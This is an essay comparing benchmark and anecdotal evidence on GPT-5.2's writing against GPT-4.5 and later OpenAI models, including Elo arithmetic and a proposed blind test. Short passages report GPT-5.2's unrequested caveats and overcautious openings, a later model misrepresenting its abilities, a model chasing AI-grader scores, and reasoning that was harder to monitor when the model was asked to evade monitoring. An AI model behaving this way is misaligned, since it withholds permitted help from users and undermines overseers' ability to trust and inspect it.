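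One prompt came from a mother who was furious with her partner and wanted a text message telling him she was leaving the children with him. The judge thought GPT-5.2 Chat had understood that she was venting, and called its message "clear, firm and honest". The rival model wrote a formal letter that included the phrase "Mark (your friend)" and promised the father plenty of time with the children, even though the mother was leaving them with him. This single example runs against the complaints of many users that GPT-5.2 was preachy when they were upset or angry.

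Surge converts the judges' choices into Elo scores, a rating system borrowed from chess. If one model's score is d points higher than another's, it should win a share of their comparisons equal to:

1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

After the release of GPT-5.4, Surge AI's *Leaderboards* page listed GPT-5.2 Chat at 1,029 points and the API version at 990. At those scores, Chat should win about 56 per cent of their comparisons. Gemini 3 Flash, with 1,088 points, should beat Chat 58 per cent of the time and the API version 64 per cent. A reader who saw only a few pairs could easily miss these differences. Each score has a margin of error of about 20 points. Even so, if the two versions of GPT-5.2 wrote equally well and the errors in their scores were independent, a gap as large as 39 points would appear only about once in a hundred tests.

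In a later, longer table from Surge AI's *Hemingway-bench*, Chat had dropped to 23rd of 35 models with 991 points, and the API version to 30th with 955. Elo scores are relative and most of the models above them were new, so the drop does not mean that their writing had got worse. Among the ten models that Surge described in its first account, Chat still came fourth and the API version fifth, behind the same two Gemini models and Claude Opus 4.5.

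The overall score combines creative, business and everyday writing, so a model that does well on marketing copy but badly on fiction can finish in the middle. Surge has a commercial interest in the results because it sells human evaluation and training data to AI developers. This is a reason to be cautious about its criticism of automated judges, which compete with its service, but less of a reason to distrust GPT-5.2's ranking, since Surge had no obvious motive to favour Google's models over OpenAI's.

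Hemingway-bench is good evidence that GPT-5.2 wrote worse than its best competitors, especially in creative work. But Surge did not include GPT-4.5, so the test cannot show whether OpenAI's models had got worse at writing.

### Public votes on GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.2

Arena, the voting site formerly called LMArena, ranks both models. Visitors type their own prompts and vote without seeing the models' names. Arena's (2026) creative writing ranking of 22 November drew on 1.5 million votes and covered 425 models. "High" in the table means the model was set to reason at length before answering.

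| OpenAI model | Place in creative writing |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 71st |
| GPT-5.1 (High) | 83rd |
| ChatGPT-4o, March 2025 version | 92nd |
| GPT-5.1 | 104th |
| GPT-5 Chat | 138th |
| GPT-5.2 (High) | 145th |
| GPT-5 (High) | 163rd |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | 203rd |

GPT-4.5 came 74 places above GPT-5.2 (High), even though GPT-5.2 was newer and much better at mathematics and code. GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all set to High, came 163rd, 83rd and 145th, which matches the recovery and second decline that some users had noticed. The voters didn't know which models they were reading, so they were unlikely to be repeating what they had heard about GPT-5.2.

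GPT-4.5's reputation for writing probably had some basis. It lost Karpathy's small poll at its launch, but Arena's far larger vote ranked it more than 100 places above the May 2024 version of GPT-4o.

The gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.2 isn't settled, partly because a ranking shows only the order of the models. In a crowded part of the table, 74 places could correspond to a small difference in scores, and so to close shares of the vote. With a lead of 20 Elo points, the higher-rated model wins 53 per cent of comparisons, and with a lead of 50 it wins 57 per cent.

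The scores are also imprecise, which makes the rankings uncertain. In the creative writing table that Arena (2026) published on 3 March, OpenAI's highest-scoring model was ninth with 1,456 points. Because it had only 694 votes, its margin of error was 23 points, and its true rank could have been anywhere from first to 29th. A model with 13,181 votes had a margin of six points.

Arena voters probably never compared GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.2 directly, because OpenAI never offered both in its API at the same time. Arena can still rank them by how each did against the same other models. If GPT-4.5 scored 30 points above a third model in the spring of 2025 and GPT-5.2 only tied with that model the next winter, GPT-4.5 would rank 30 points above GPT-5.2. This assumes that voters wanted the same things in both periods. If they had grown tired of polished AI prose by the time GPT-5.2 arrived, or had begun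 to set harder prompts, the comparison would be off by an unknown amount.

The entry in 145th place is a reasoning version, whereas most people who chatted with GPT-5.2 were probably using Instant. The version in ChatGPT did better in Arena's overall ranking, which covers questions of every kind. CodeSOTA's *AI Text Arena* listed it in seventh place, with 1,482 points, plus or minus six. But the overall score also depends on correct answers to factual and technical questions, so a model could rank seventh and still write poor stories. AIGazine reported that an updated version in February 2026 had scored 40 points more than the earlier GPT-5.2, enough to win about 56 per cent of comparisons against it. Two tests of "GPT-5.2" a month apart could therefore have used noticeably different models.

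Extra reasoning does not seem to have hurt GPT-5.2's creative writing. GPT-5.1 ranked higher with reasoning set to High than without that setting, and most Claude models also did slightly better in the versions that reason first, though several DeepSeek models did worse. These results suggest that a model can think at length before writing a story without making the story worse, but they don't show whether earlier training in reasoning had changed GPT-5.2's style.

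### Rankings by language models

In *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*, Mowshowitz noted with some surprise that GPT-5.2 came third on "EQ Bench", behind Kimi K2 and a model called Horizon Alpha. He did not specify which of the EQ-Bench site's tests he meant. The one with that name, EQ-Bench 3, measures emotional intelligence and is separate from the site's two writing tests.

In EQ-Bench 3, models act out difficult conversations and an automated judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compares their responses. The ranking is based on eight qualities, including empathy, depth of insight and how well the message suits its recipient. EQ-Bench also rates how warm, humanlike and moralising each model is, but these ratings don't affect the ranking, so a model could come third while sounding cold and preachy. If Mowshowitz meant this test, the result shows that the judge rated GPT-5.2 highly for handling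 emotional situations, but it is weak evidence about the model's prose.

In the site's test of short creative writing, each model answers 32 prompts three times, and an automated judge scores the 96 texts against a rubric and compares them in pairs, according to LLM Stats' *Creative Writing v3*.

GPT-5.2's best result for fiction came in a benchmark run by Lech Mazur, a developer. Models write short stories that must include ten assigned elements, such as a character, an object and a tone. Language models then compare pairs of stories written to the same brief, and Mazur measures and corrects for their bias towards whichever story they see first. In the April 2026 ranking, GPT-5.2 at medium reasoning effort came fifth of 23 models, with an estimated 84 per cent chance of beating a typical rival.

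In an earlier version of the benchmark, each model wrote 500 stories, and seven language models graded them from 0 to 10 using 16 questions about plot, character, originality and the use of the assigned elements. Epoch AI labels the benchmark "flawed" on its *Lech Mazur Writing* page, which stops at the last table of that kind, from August 2025. That table covered 50 models but came too early to include GPT-5.2. Epoch explains that the newer ratings can't be combined with the old grades because the newer ratings depend on which models are in the pool. A model's rating can change when a competitor joins, even though its stories are the same. A grade for GPT-4.5 from the old version therefore can't be compared with GPT-5.2's rating in the new one.

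NC-Bench is narrower and tests for particular bad habits in models' prose. Higher scores are better. Scores from different versions of the benchmark may not be comparable, so the figures here all come from one early 2026 version, which covered 80 models. The rankings in its tables are misleading. On one test GPT-5.2 ranked 77th, below several models with lower scores, so the scores are a better guide.

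GPT-5.2 did well at avoiding words that have become typical of AI writing. It scored nearly twice the average of 32 per cent on NC Bench's *AI-ism word frequency*. It also scored well above the average of 75 per cent on NC Bench's *Pronoun-first sentence starts*, which tests how often sentences begin with words like "he" or "she".

GPT-5.2 did worse on NC Bench's tests of sentence construction. It scored 76.9 per cent on *"Not X but Y" pattern overuse*, compared with 89.3 for GPT-5 and an average of 86.5. OpenAI's own sample about baseball ended with a "not X but Y" sentence. On *Sentence opener variety*, GPT-5.2 scored 42.7 per cent, below GPT-5.1's 54.4 and the average of 59.4. The largest drop was on *Name drop frequency*, where GPT-5.2 scored 28.0 per cent, compared with 71.7 for GPT-5.1 and an average of 66.0.

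These scores partly support the users who found GPT-5.2's writing worse than GPT-5.1's. They also show how a model can stop using the most mocked words and still sound mechanical, because it repeats sentence structures instead. The scores are more useful for describing GPT-5.2's style than for judging its quality, since a writer may have good reasons to start three sentences in a row the same way, and a story with none of these faults can still be dull.

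### Why the results differ so much

Hemingway-bench and Mazur's benchmark rank some of the same models very differently. This table compares Surge's earlier twelve-model table with Mazur's April 2026 ranking.

| Model | Hemingway-bench, of 12 | Mazur's benchmark, of 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1st | 15th |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4th | 4th |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6th | 6th |
| Kimi K2.5 | joint 7th | 8th |
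| GPT-5.2 | 11th | 5th |

The two Claude models and Kimi K2.5 rank in the same order in Surge's and Mazur's tests, but Gemini 3.1 Pro falls from first of the five models to last, and GPT-5.2 rises from last to second. Random error is unlikely to explain changes that large. Surge used GPT-5.2's default setting and Mazur used medium reasoning, but the tasks and judges differed much more than the settings did.

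Writing a story that has to include ten assigned elements is partly an exercise in following instructions. GPT-5.2 was strong at that, as Shumer had found when he asked for fifty plot ideas. A judge can also check fairly easily whether a story includes elements such as a lighthouse and a motive of revenge. Hemingway-bench had more open requests, where the model had to decide what would make the piece interesting. GPT-5.2 may really have been good at the first kind of task and mediocre at the second.

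The choice of judge may matter even more. Surge gives the example of a request for a short story in the style of the American novelist Rita Mae Brown about going from high school to college. Kimi K2 wrote that time moved "like a hound circling a tree, nose to bark, tail to the past". The professional writer who judged the story counted four metaphors in the first five sentences and called the effect "excessive to the point of parody". The story also continued well past the move to college, until the narrator had a law degree, two novels and an ex-wife. Several human judges preferred Gemini 3 Flash's version.

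EQ-Bench's automated judge chose Kimi K2's story over Gemini's, rating it better on seven of nine criteria, including coherence and following instructions. Gemini's story did better only on avoiding verbosity and "poetic overload". So the judge marked Kimi K2's story down for excess, but the story's many literary devices counted for more in the overall verdict. An automated judge can treat each additional metaphor as another sign of creativity, even when a human reader would probably find it tiresome.

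According to Surge, EQ-Bench's scoring agreed with Surge's expert writers "as little as 43%" of the time. Choosing between two texts at random would produce 50% agreement on average, so 43% is slightly worse than chance. But "as little as" suggests that this was the lowest of several results, and Surge does not say how many comparisons it was based on. Random choices would produce agreement of 43% or lower about one time in ten if there were 100 comparisons, but almost never if there were 1,000.

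Academic research is more favourable to automated judges, but not enough to justify replacing readers with them. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) built LitBench, a test using 2,480 pairs of Reddit stories for which people's preferences are known. The best general-purpose judge they tried, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which EQ-Bench also uses, agreed with people 73 per cent of the time. Judges trained on other Reddit stories did better.

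The gap between 73 and 43 per cent may come mostly from differences between the texts. Stories on Reddit range from excellent to barely readable, so one story in a pair will often be obviously better. Leading models all write fluently, so a judge comparing two of their stories has to notice subtler faults, such as a metaphor that makes no sense. The judges also differed, since Reddit users were choosing what they enjoyed and Surge's judges were assessing the writing professionally. Ordinary readers, like language models, tend to rate models' stories as more creative than people's. Experts' ratings are closer to measures of novelty and surprise, on which models do relatively badly.

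Even a fairly accurate automated judge makes real differences between models look smaller. Suppose readers prefer one model's story in 55 per cent of pairs, and the judge agrees with them 73 per cent of the time, whichever model they prefer. The judge will pick that model in 0.73 × 0.55 + 0.27 × 0.45 = 52.3 per cent of pairs. If it agrees with readers only 43 per cent of the time, it will pick that model in 49.3 per cent of pairs and rank the two models in the wrong order.

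Surge objects that Arena's voters often spend only a few seconds on each pair of responses, which favours confident prose, polished formatting and punchy phrases. Voters can miss problems that emerge slowly, such as in stories Surge has seen where a character sits down in a diner booth and later falls out of a chair that was never there. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't explain GPT-5.2's low ranking very well. Users complained that GPT-5.2 used too many bullet points and tried to sound authoritative, so a bias towards confident, heavily formatted text should have helped it. Arena's voters are also more like the users who complained than a panel of screenwriters is, so their hurried votes are relevant evidence of whether ordinary users had reason to be disappointed.

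I would be wrong to average these results.

### A test that could settle the question

None of these tests measured whether GPT-5.2's writing was hard to read, which was Hylak's complaint at the town hall. Surge's judges rated coherence and verbosity, but its ranking combines all the ratings into one score. Most of the other tests are about fiction. A decisive test would have to measure clarity and literary quality separately, because GPT-5.2 could have become worse at one and better at the other.

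The organisers would choose the prompts before seeing any answers, dividing them between explanations, everyday letters and stories. GPT-4.5, GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5.2 Thinking would each answer every prompt once, with separate results for the two GPT-5.2 versions. One group of readers would see a GPT-4.5 text and a GPT-5.2 text in random order, without the models' names, and say which was better written or that they were about the same. Another group would read a single text against the clock and answer questions about its content, much as Kirchner and colleagues timed people checking maths solutions. This would measure whether readers had understood the text, rather than how clear they found it. Repeating part of the test without bullet points and bold type would show how much of any difference came from the formatting.

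How many comparisons the test needs depends on the size of the difference it has to detect. Suppose that readers really do prefer GPT-4.5's writing 55 per cent of the time, and that the organisers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting this. They also want no more than a 5 per cent chance of announcing a difference when there is none. The standard formula is:

n = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45))² / (0.55 − 0.50)²

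The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent limit on false alarms, and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance of success. The two terms in the upper bracket are 0.98 and 0.42, which add up to 1.40. Squaring that gives 1.96, and dividing by 0.0025 gives about 780 comparisons. GPT-4.5 would have to win at least 53.5 per cent of these for the result to be significant.

Detecting a larger difference takes far fewer comparisons. If readers preferred GPT-4.5 in 60 per cent of comparisons, about 190 would be enough. Hemingway-bench has 5,000 comparisons, but its ten models form 45 pairs, so each pair would get only about 110 if Surge divided them evenly. From those 110 alone, Surge would detect a preference of 55 to 45 less than a fifth of the time. It can do better by combining results across opponents, as Arena does.

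The 780 comparisons also have to be independent. If ten people judge the same pair of stories, their votes will tend to agree, because one of the stories may have turned out well. The number of votes required is then multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of votes on each pair and ρ is the correlation between them. With ten votes on each pair and a modest correlation of 0.1, the test needs 1.9 times as many votes, or nearly 1,500. Using 780 different prompts, with one reader for each, would be better.

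An automated judge would be cheaper, but it would need far more comparisons to detect a difference. At 73 per cent agreement, the preference of 55 to 45 shrinks to 52.3 to 47.7, and the number of comparisons needed rises to about 3,700. A computer can easily make that many, but if the judge consistently favours metaphor, more comparisons will only make a wrong answer look more certain.

The hardest part now is getting the GPT-4.5 texts. People who saved their chats probably kept the ones they liked, which would make GPT-4.5 look better than it was. A complete set of answers from an older benchmark, including the failures, would be fairer. Researchers could give GPT-5.2 the same prompts, if OpenAI still offers it, and have new readers judge both sets at the same time, so that changing tastes wouldn't affect the comparison.

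## Whether OpenAI's later models write better

OpenAI's later models corrected some of GPT-5.2's faults, starting with the needless caveats. There is much weaker evidence that any of them writes better than GPT-4.5. When GPT-6.2 came out in November 2026, almost ten months after the town hall, early testers complained of confusing answers, and Altman again said that OpenAI had more work to do.

### What changed with GPT-5.3 Instant

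OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant on 3 March 2026, five weeks after the town hall, to replace GPT-5.2 Instant as ChatGPT's standard model. OpenAI called it "a stronger writing partner" and described tone and conversational flow as "nuanced problems that don't always show up in benchmarks". It reported that the model made up facts between 9.6 and 26.8 per cent less often, depending on the test, but gave no such figure for prose. Readers had to judge the writing from the paired replies in the launch post.

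The archery reply improved most. GPT-5.2 Instant's reply began with what the model could not do, whereas GPT-5.3 Instant's began with an offer to help, followed by questions about the bow, the distance and the wind, and a worked example. In the example, an arrow that leaves the bow at about 91 metres per second would fly roughly 845 metres without air resistance, but real arrows usually reach only 200 to 350 metres. The older reply gave formulas but no such figures. The newer reply still had too many questions, and it ended by repeating those about the distance and the type of bow.

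The change in the dating reply was smaller than OpenAI suggested. The company wrote that the new model "jumps straight into the answer" without first assuring the user that they are not broken. But the reply begins with the assurance that people who struggle to date in San Francisco usually don't have "something wrong with them". A later heading reads "You might not be the problem", and the analysis ends with "Not a personal failure." The reply is also longer, with nine numbered sections instead of six. It mentions the way the user talks about relationships and their coming move to New York, neither of which appears in the printed question. ChatGPT may have remembered these details from earlier conversations, or the model may have invented them.

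In the baseball reply, GPT-5.3 Instant named the right signing, Kyle Tucker's four-year contract with the Los Angeles Dodgers, but its style was almost the same as GPT-5.2's. Both replies used numbered headings, bullet points and emoji. GPT-5.2 ended by calling its signing a signal, and GPT-5.3 ended by saying that the deal "isn't just about the Dodgers getting better" but about where baseball is heading.

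So OpenAI had dealt with the caveats and some of the preachiness but done little about the lists that made GPT-5.2 tiring to read. It admitted that the new model could still sound "stilted or overly literal" in languages such as Japanese and Korean.

The lighter tone may have made the model worse in other ways. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.3 Instant for smoother everyday conversations and better search* reported that the new model was worse than GPT-5.2 Instant at catching content that OpenAI prohibits, and did slightly worse on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions. OpenAI changed other things too, so these results don't prove that fewer caveats made the model less safe. But they fit the view that GPT-5.2's caution came partly from work on safety and had little to do with the effort spent on coding.

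### The two mailman poems

OpenAI also published a new poem about the Philadelphia mailman on his last round. It said the poem "builds emotion through observed detail" and ends without explaining the feeling.

The claim about detail is largely right. The new poem has a stoop with a "chipped blue rail" and a dog that waits at a gate. For forty years the man has carried "births, apologies, court summons" and postcards of "beaches he never saw". The postcards are the best thing in the poem, because they let the reader infer that his life has been narrow. Details such as the court summons also make it hard to turn this into a poem about a milkman, which would be easy to do with GPT-5.2's poem.

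OpenAI was too generous about the ending. The last mailbox's lid closes with a sound "like something gentle ending", which tells the reader what to feel, much as GPT-5.2 did with "the tenderness of leaving". The comparison then changes to a door that shuts "finally, quietly", and the model added a mailbox emoji after the last word.

The poems also have more in common than OpenAI's comparison suggests:

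| | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant |
|---|---|---|
| The houses | streets "seem to lean in" | rowhouses "lean close together" |
| The last load | "the envelope is light" | "The last sack is light today" |
| The farewell | "Neighbors wave from windows" | "a woman waves" |
| The final stop | "his hands tremble" | "his hands move slowly" |

Both models seem to have started with the most obvious ideas about a postman's last day, and GPT-5.3 added better details. Someone who read only GPT-5.3's poem would probably not notice how conventional its outline is. *Verbalized Sampling* traced much of this kind of repetition to preference training, which both models presumably had.

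The new poem is better, but it is only one poem, and OpenAI chose the pair without saying how many attempts it had made with either model. The comparison also concerns literary writing by GPT-5.3 Instant, whereas Altman had mostly spoken at the town hall about clear communication by models that also write code. GPT-5.3 Instant was not the model OpenAI recommended for serious programming.

### From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol

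There is much less evidence about the next releases. OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026 with a table of headline results that compared it with GPT-5.4 on coding, office work, mathematics, web research and computer security. None of these results measured prose, so they do not show whether either model's writing had improved. In GDPval, the test of professional work, GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9 per cent of the comparisons, up from 83.0 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 70.9 per cent for GPT-5.2, but that score covers much more than the wording.

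OpenAI promised little about GPT-5.5 Thinking's writing beyond "smarter and more concise answers". Testers of GPT-5.5 Pro found its responses better structured and more comprehensive than those of GPT-5.4 Pro, and some had used it to criticise manuscripts over several drafts. Editing takes some of the same judgement as writing, but a model that criticises manuscripts well may still write badly. The early independent reactions, from the I Like Kill Nerds blog and LMArena's voters, were lukewarm.

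GPT-5.5 Instant replaced GPT-5.3 Instant as ChatGPT's default model on 5 May. According to *GPT-5.5 Instant Prompt Migration*, a guide on the website FindSkill, OpenAI's figures showed that the new model used 30.2 per cent fewer words. The guide also reports fewer emoji and far fewer offers of further help. These are improvements if the missing words were padding. But OpenAI updated the model on 28 May to make it more readable, so shorter answers had evidently not been enough.

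GPT-5.6 Sol followed, and OpenAI's later comparisons between it and GPT-6 Astra also leave out prose quality. In one OpenAI test, GPT-5.6 Sol was three times as likely as GPT-6 Astra to misrepresent what it could do. That is a fault of honesty or self-knowledge, which a model can have even if it writes clearly.

### Whether the reasoning models became easier to read

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the most capable version of GPT-6. It is a better test of what Altman meant by good writing, because OpenAI built it for its most demanding coding and reasoning work. The other versions are Sol, which is cheaper and meant for similar work, and Terra, which is faster.

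OpenAI's post *GPT-6 Astra* says that the model writes clear documents in the user's style and that the company trained it to include only the context that matters. The post quotes two customers who noticed a difference. Silas Alberti of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, found the model's reports on software tests "clearer and more concise". John Crepezzi of the trading firm Jane Street said that it communicates "in a way that's easier for developers to follow". Both were talking about the kind of text Altman had in mind, and people who read such messages all day are well placed to judge them. But OpenAI selected the quotations to promote the model, and neither man described a blind comparison. The post's results tables cover subjects from computer use to cybersecurity but include no test of writing.

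OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, written for developers, warns that Astra "tends toward detailed, formatted responses" and may repeat the same phrases in different sessions. It offers instructions that developers can paste in to correct this. One asks for plain paragraphs with few lists. Another tells the model to avoid words like "delve" and "leverage", closing summaries, and sentences of the form "This isn't about X. It's about Y." It also bans invented labels such as "editorial-row layouts", which force the reader to work out how the words relate.

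OpenAI wrote these instructions in response to behaviour it had seen in Astra, so its best model nine months later still had much of what people disliked in GPT-5.2, including the lists, the stock contrasts and the compressed phrasing. Developers can write the instructions once for everyone using their product, but someone using ChatGPT has to know what to ask for. If the instructions work, Astra can already write plainly and the problem is its default style, much as Aladdin Kumar found with GPT-5.2.

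The guide describes a stranger problem when several copies of the model divide up a task. The messages they send one another may contain "grammar or spacing errors". OpenAI says a person may read these messages, and suggests reminding the model to put spaces between words in both the messages and its final answer. Training that rewards the finished work would be expected to produce such errors, because the messages can help the copies succeed even if a person would struggle to read them, but OpenAI doesn't say that this is the cause.

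OpenAI found Astra's hidden reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's in tests that explicitly asked the model to evade monitoring, partly because Astra could solve problems with fewer written steps. A customer might therefore get a clearer report from a model whose reasoning is harder to inspect. Kirchner and colleagues had proposed separating the reasoning from the explanation to help the reader, but a clear explanation is less reassuring if nobody can check it against the reasoning.

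Reviewers at Every, a media company that writes about AI, were fairly positive about Astra's prose. After the staff ran a series of comparisons, Katie Parrott wrote that they would try it for writing and consulting work but keep using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 to build a complicated product. This reverses the usual complaint about OpenAI's models, but it is only a cautious recommendation to try Astra.

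OpenAI's guide for developers recommends GPT-6.1 Terra for "clear, natural writing" and for drafting and revising text, and Astra for the hardest reasoning and coding. This fits poorly with Altman's view that one general model should excel at everything. Price and speed may explain the recommendation, since few people need the most capable model to revise an email. But if a fast, efficient model writes clear prose, then clarity, at least, doesn't depend on using the largest model available.

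### Complaints about GPT-6.2

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* has sections on professional work, web design and "cleaner code style" but none on prose. According to Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, the accompanying developer guide says that Astra now writes more concisely by default and suggests that developers reconsider any instructions they had added to keep it brief.

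Concise answers were not always clear. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*, reported that early testers had received confusing responses and that the model got stuck in unproductive loops and abandoned tasks too early, despite its impressive benchmark scores. OpenAI thought that some testers had missed last-minute improvements, but accepted that it could make the models better to use. Zhang (2026), in *深度实测 GPT-6.2*, a hands-on test for the Chinese technology site ifanr, praised Astra's 3D modelling, games and web pages but found it weak at writing, long tasks and communication. Zhang was writing for Chinese readers, so the criticism may partly concern the model's Chinese.

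These reviews appeared within about a day of the launch, when opinions of a model are least reliable. But opinions had not improved much by 27 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, described feedback on the model as mostly negative and thought it solved extremely hard problems but struggled to work out what the user wanted. Mowshowitz also found it very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader would rate highly, though this remark was about tasks in general rather than prose. If OpenAI also uses automated judges to train the model's prose, the same tendency could produce text that scores well but irritates people, as happened in Jia and colleagues' experiment with an ordinary reward model.

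Altman's announcement of GPT-6.2, which Mowshowitz quotes, sounds much like the answer at the town hall. He said the new models were "very smart", but OpenAI had "more work ahead of us on making the models nice to work with" and would prioritise that in upcoming releases. Being nice to work with covers more than prose, such as whether a model follows instructions and finishes its tasks. Still, a model that gives confusing answers does not meet the standard of clear communication that Altman set in January.

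### What Altman expected of poetry

Altman had discussed a more ambitious standard, poetry, before GPT-5.2 came out. In *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, a Conversations with Tyler interview recorded on 17 October 2025, Tyler Cowen asked him how good GPT-6 would be at poetry. Cowen guessed that within a year OpenAI would have a model that could match Pablo Neruda's median poem. Altman would not make a forecast for GPT-6 or GPT-7 specifically, but he expected that Cowen would eventually read a model's poem and call it "a real poet's okay poem".

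Cowen judged that the guess came true in two months with GPT-5.2, the model whose writing Altman later said OpenAI had screwed up. The two judgements are compatible, because a short poem gives a model a single well-defined task, and a reader who asks for one is ready to read slowly. Someone who wants to know why a program crashed has less patience with a striking phrase.

Cowen and Altman disagreed about whether models will write the very best poems. Cowen expected them to reach about 8.8 out of ten within a few years and perhaps never a ten. He worried that developers train models against rubrics, but a great poem may have something no rubric covers, so more of this training could even be counterproductive. Altman replied that people who cannot write a ten may still be able to recognise one, and that this might be all the training needs.

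Reinforcement learning does work that way in principle, because a judge only has to score poems that the model has written. But the model must write a great poem before anyone can reward it. Suppose it does so once in 100,000 attempts. A judge who reads 500 poems then has about a 0.5 per cent chance of seeing one. An automated judge could read all 100,000, but it would have to distinguish the great poem from thousands that merely resemble great poetry. Training on good poems might gradually make great ones more common, but not if great poems differ from good ones in kind, as Cowen worried they do.

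Cowen also doubted that any individual could reliably recognise a poem that deserved ten out of ten, since people seem to settle such questions collectively over a long time. Altman accepted that taste drifts, but thought that whatever process people use could still provide a training signal. He added that models would write a ten and that Cowen would not care, because readers value knowing that a person wrote the poem. He said chess players still care about beating each other even though computers play far better. If he is right, a model's poem could win every blind comparison and still disappoint readers who knew that a model wrote it.

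### How far Altman's hope came true

At the town hall, Altman said he hoped later GPT-5.x models would write much better than GPT-4.5. That is harder than improving on GPT-5.2 but easier than matching the best models from other companies, at least now that those companies have had another year and a half to improve them.

OpenAI improved on GPT-5.2 in some respects. Readers can compare the two archery replies and see that the new one is more helpful, and the new poem has details that the old one lacked. For the reasoning models, the evidence of improvement comes mainly from statements by OpenAI's customers, and the company's own guide is evidence against it. One forum user came to think better of GPT-5.2 after the newer models arrived.

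It is much less clear whether any later model beat GPT-4.5. OpenAI compared GPT-5.3 Instant with GPT-5.2 Instant, GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4, and GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. A model can improve on its immediate predecessor and still be worse than an older model. Suppose GPT-4.5 led GPT-5.2 by 50 Elo points, meaning readers preferred it in 57 per cent of comparisons. A successor that beat GPT-5.2 in 55 per cent of comparisons would gain only 35 points. It would still trail GPT-4.5 by 15 points and win about 48 per cent of comparisons against it. A second improvement of the same size would give only a small lead over GPT-4.5, with wins in about 53 per cent of comparisons.

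The 50 points are only an illustration, and several releases could have closed the gap. But two of the changes after GPT-5.2, fewer caveats and fewer words, would hardly help a novelist who missed GPT-4.5's range of voices. No good evidence shows that the GPT-5.x models met Altman's standard before GPT-6 replaced them.

OpenAI's later models come closer to rivals in fiction than GPT-5.2 did in Surge AI's tests. In an October 2026 sample of 50 stories written under constraints, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reportedly scored 1.00 and GPT-6 Astra 0.99. If these are averages on a scale from 0 to 1, losing half a point on a single story would account for the gap, so the result cannot separate the two models. The scores also don't show that both write superbly, because a test on which every model gets almost full marks doesn't measure the differences readers care about, and the scores partly reflect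 how well a model follows the constraints. Parrott's recommendation also suggests that Astra was competitive, but Zhang's review of its successor listed writing among its weaknesses. OpenAI has probably caught up on stories written to a brief, but it isn't clear that it has caught up on prose in general.

### What it would mean if prose and coding improved together

OpenAI's models kept improving at coding. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of repairs to existing software, rose from 55.6 per cent for GPT-5.2 Thinking to 57.7 for GPT-5.4 and 58.6 for GPT-5.5. If the same models had also improved at writing, the strictest version of interference, in which every gain in coding makes prose worse, would be wrong.

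Even if a later model writes better than its predecessor, its coding training could still have held its prose back. Suppose its prose scores four points higher. Training on writing could have added four points while the coding training had no effect, or it could have added seven while the coding training took away three. Outsiders couldn't tell which had happened, but OpenAI could test it by training a copy with the same work on writing and no extra coding. If the copy gained seven points, coding had been holding the prose back, and if it gained only four, neglect of writing would be the better explanation for the earlier decline.

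Even the premise is doubtful for the GPT-5.x models, because the clearest improvements in prose were in Instant, while the coding scores came from the reasoning models. GPT-6 Astra is a better example. It scored 57.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, compared with 37.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and customers found its messages easier to follow. If they were right, a company can train a model heavily on code and still get clearer messages from it. That would not show which change helped, because OpenAI credited Astra's progress to advances in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together.

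GPT-5.3 Instant is more informative about the base model. Reports claimed that GPT-5.5 was the first fully retrained base since GPT-4.5. If so, OpenAI removed the caveats and got a more concrete poem from GPT-5.3 Instant without replacing the base, so size cannot have been the main cause of those faults. It may still explain a narrow range of styles.

GPT-6.2 looks more like a repeat of GPT-5.2, with strong results in technical work and complaints about how the model communicates. Either neglect or interference could produce that pattern. But OpenAI had known about the problem since January at the latest, so by November it can't have been a simple oversight. Altman's promise to prioritise writing in upcoming releases implies that OpenAI put something else first in this one, which favours neglect. He might also have said this if the company had tried to fix the writing and found it harder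 than expected.
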